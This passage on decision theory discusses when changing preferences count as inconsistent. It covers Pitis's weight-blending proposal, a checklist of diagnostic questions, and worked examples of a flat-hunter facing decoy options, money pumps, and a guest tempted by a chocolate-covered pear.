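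Pitis also argues against keeping to a plan forever. Under full dynamic consistency, the first day's preferences govern every later day, but a woman of 40 may not want to live by the weights she chose at 20. As a compromise, he proposes mixing the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step, so that old preferences gradually fade. In one example, the procrastinator slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. If the inherited weights have a share of 0.9, the best course is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. This gives the later self most of what she now wants, and by the first day's standards it is worth 3.105, only slightly less than the 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

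### Questions for judging a case

To judge whether a particular shift is inconsistent, one can ask these questions:

1. Did the menu change in a way that gave the agent a better option or new information?
2. Did the agent's own situation change?
3. Did an option's relation to the others change, and could the agent reasonably care about that relation?
4. Would the agent stand by both choices after seeing them side by side?
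5. Could someone who explained the whole scheme in advance still make the agent pay for something that was free?

When flat D becomes available alongside A, B and C, the flat-hunter in the main example switches her choice from B to D, which is €150 better for her. She would stand by both choices. Since one ranking (D, B, C, A) explains them, no series of swaps that she prefers at each step can bring her back to the flat she started with.

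Suppose instead that E appears and she switches from B to A because she kept her old weights. A dominates E, but that doesn't make A any nicer to live in, and neither her income nor her working day has changed. If she had learned from E's rent that rents near her office were about to rise, switching to A might make sense, but she has learned nothing of the kind. Once someone points out the error in her weights, she will want to take the choice back.

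Until then, an agent could charge her €20 to move into A while he advertises E, and another €20 to return to B after he withdraws the advertisement. She could avoid paying by looking ahead, so the possibility of losing money this way is weaker evidence of a mistake than her own second thoughts.

The smell of the chocolate-covered pear makes William take the big banana instead of a small apple. He doesn't want the pear and learns nothing from it about the other fruit. Taking the last banana is equally impolite with or without the pear, so only his own state has changed. The diner who wants no more lamb has also changed, and her choice is justified because more lamb would now do less for her. William's choice isn't obviously justified, since he has merely stopped thinking about the other guests.

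Whether William made a mistake depends mostly on whether he would stand by both choices. He made one by his own standards if he is embarrassed the next morning, but not if he thinks manners are out of place at a party with chocolate. Dietrich and List call him weak-willed, which suggests he will be embarrassed. A host could even sell him the banana whenever the pear is on the table and the apple whenever it isn't. If William knows this about himself, he can ask the host to leave the pear in the kitchen.
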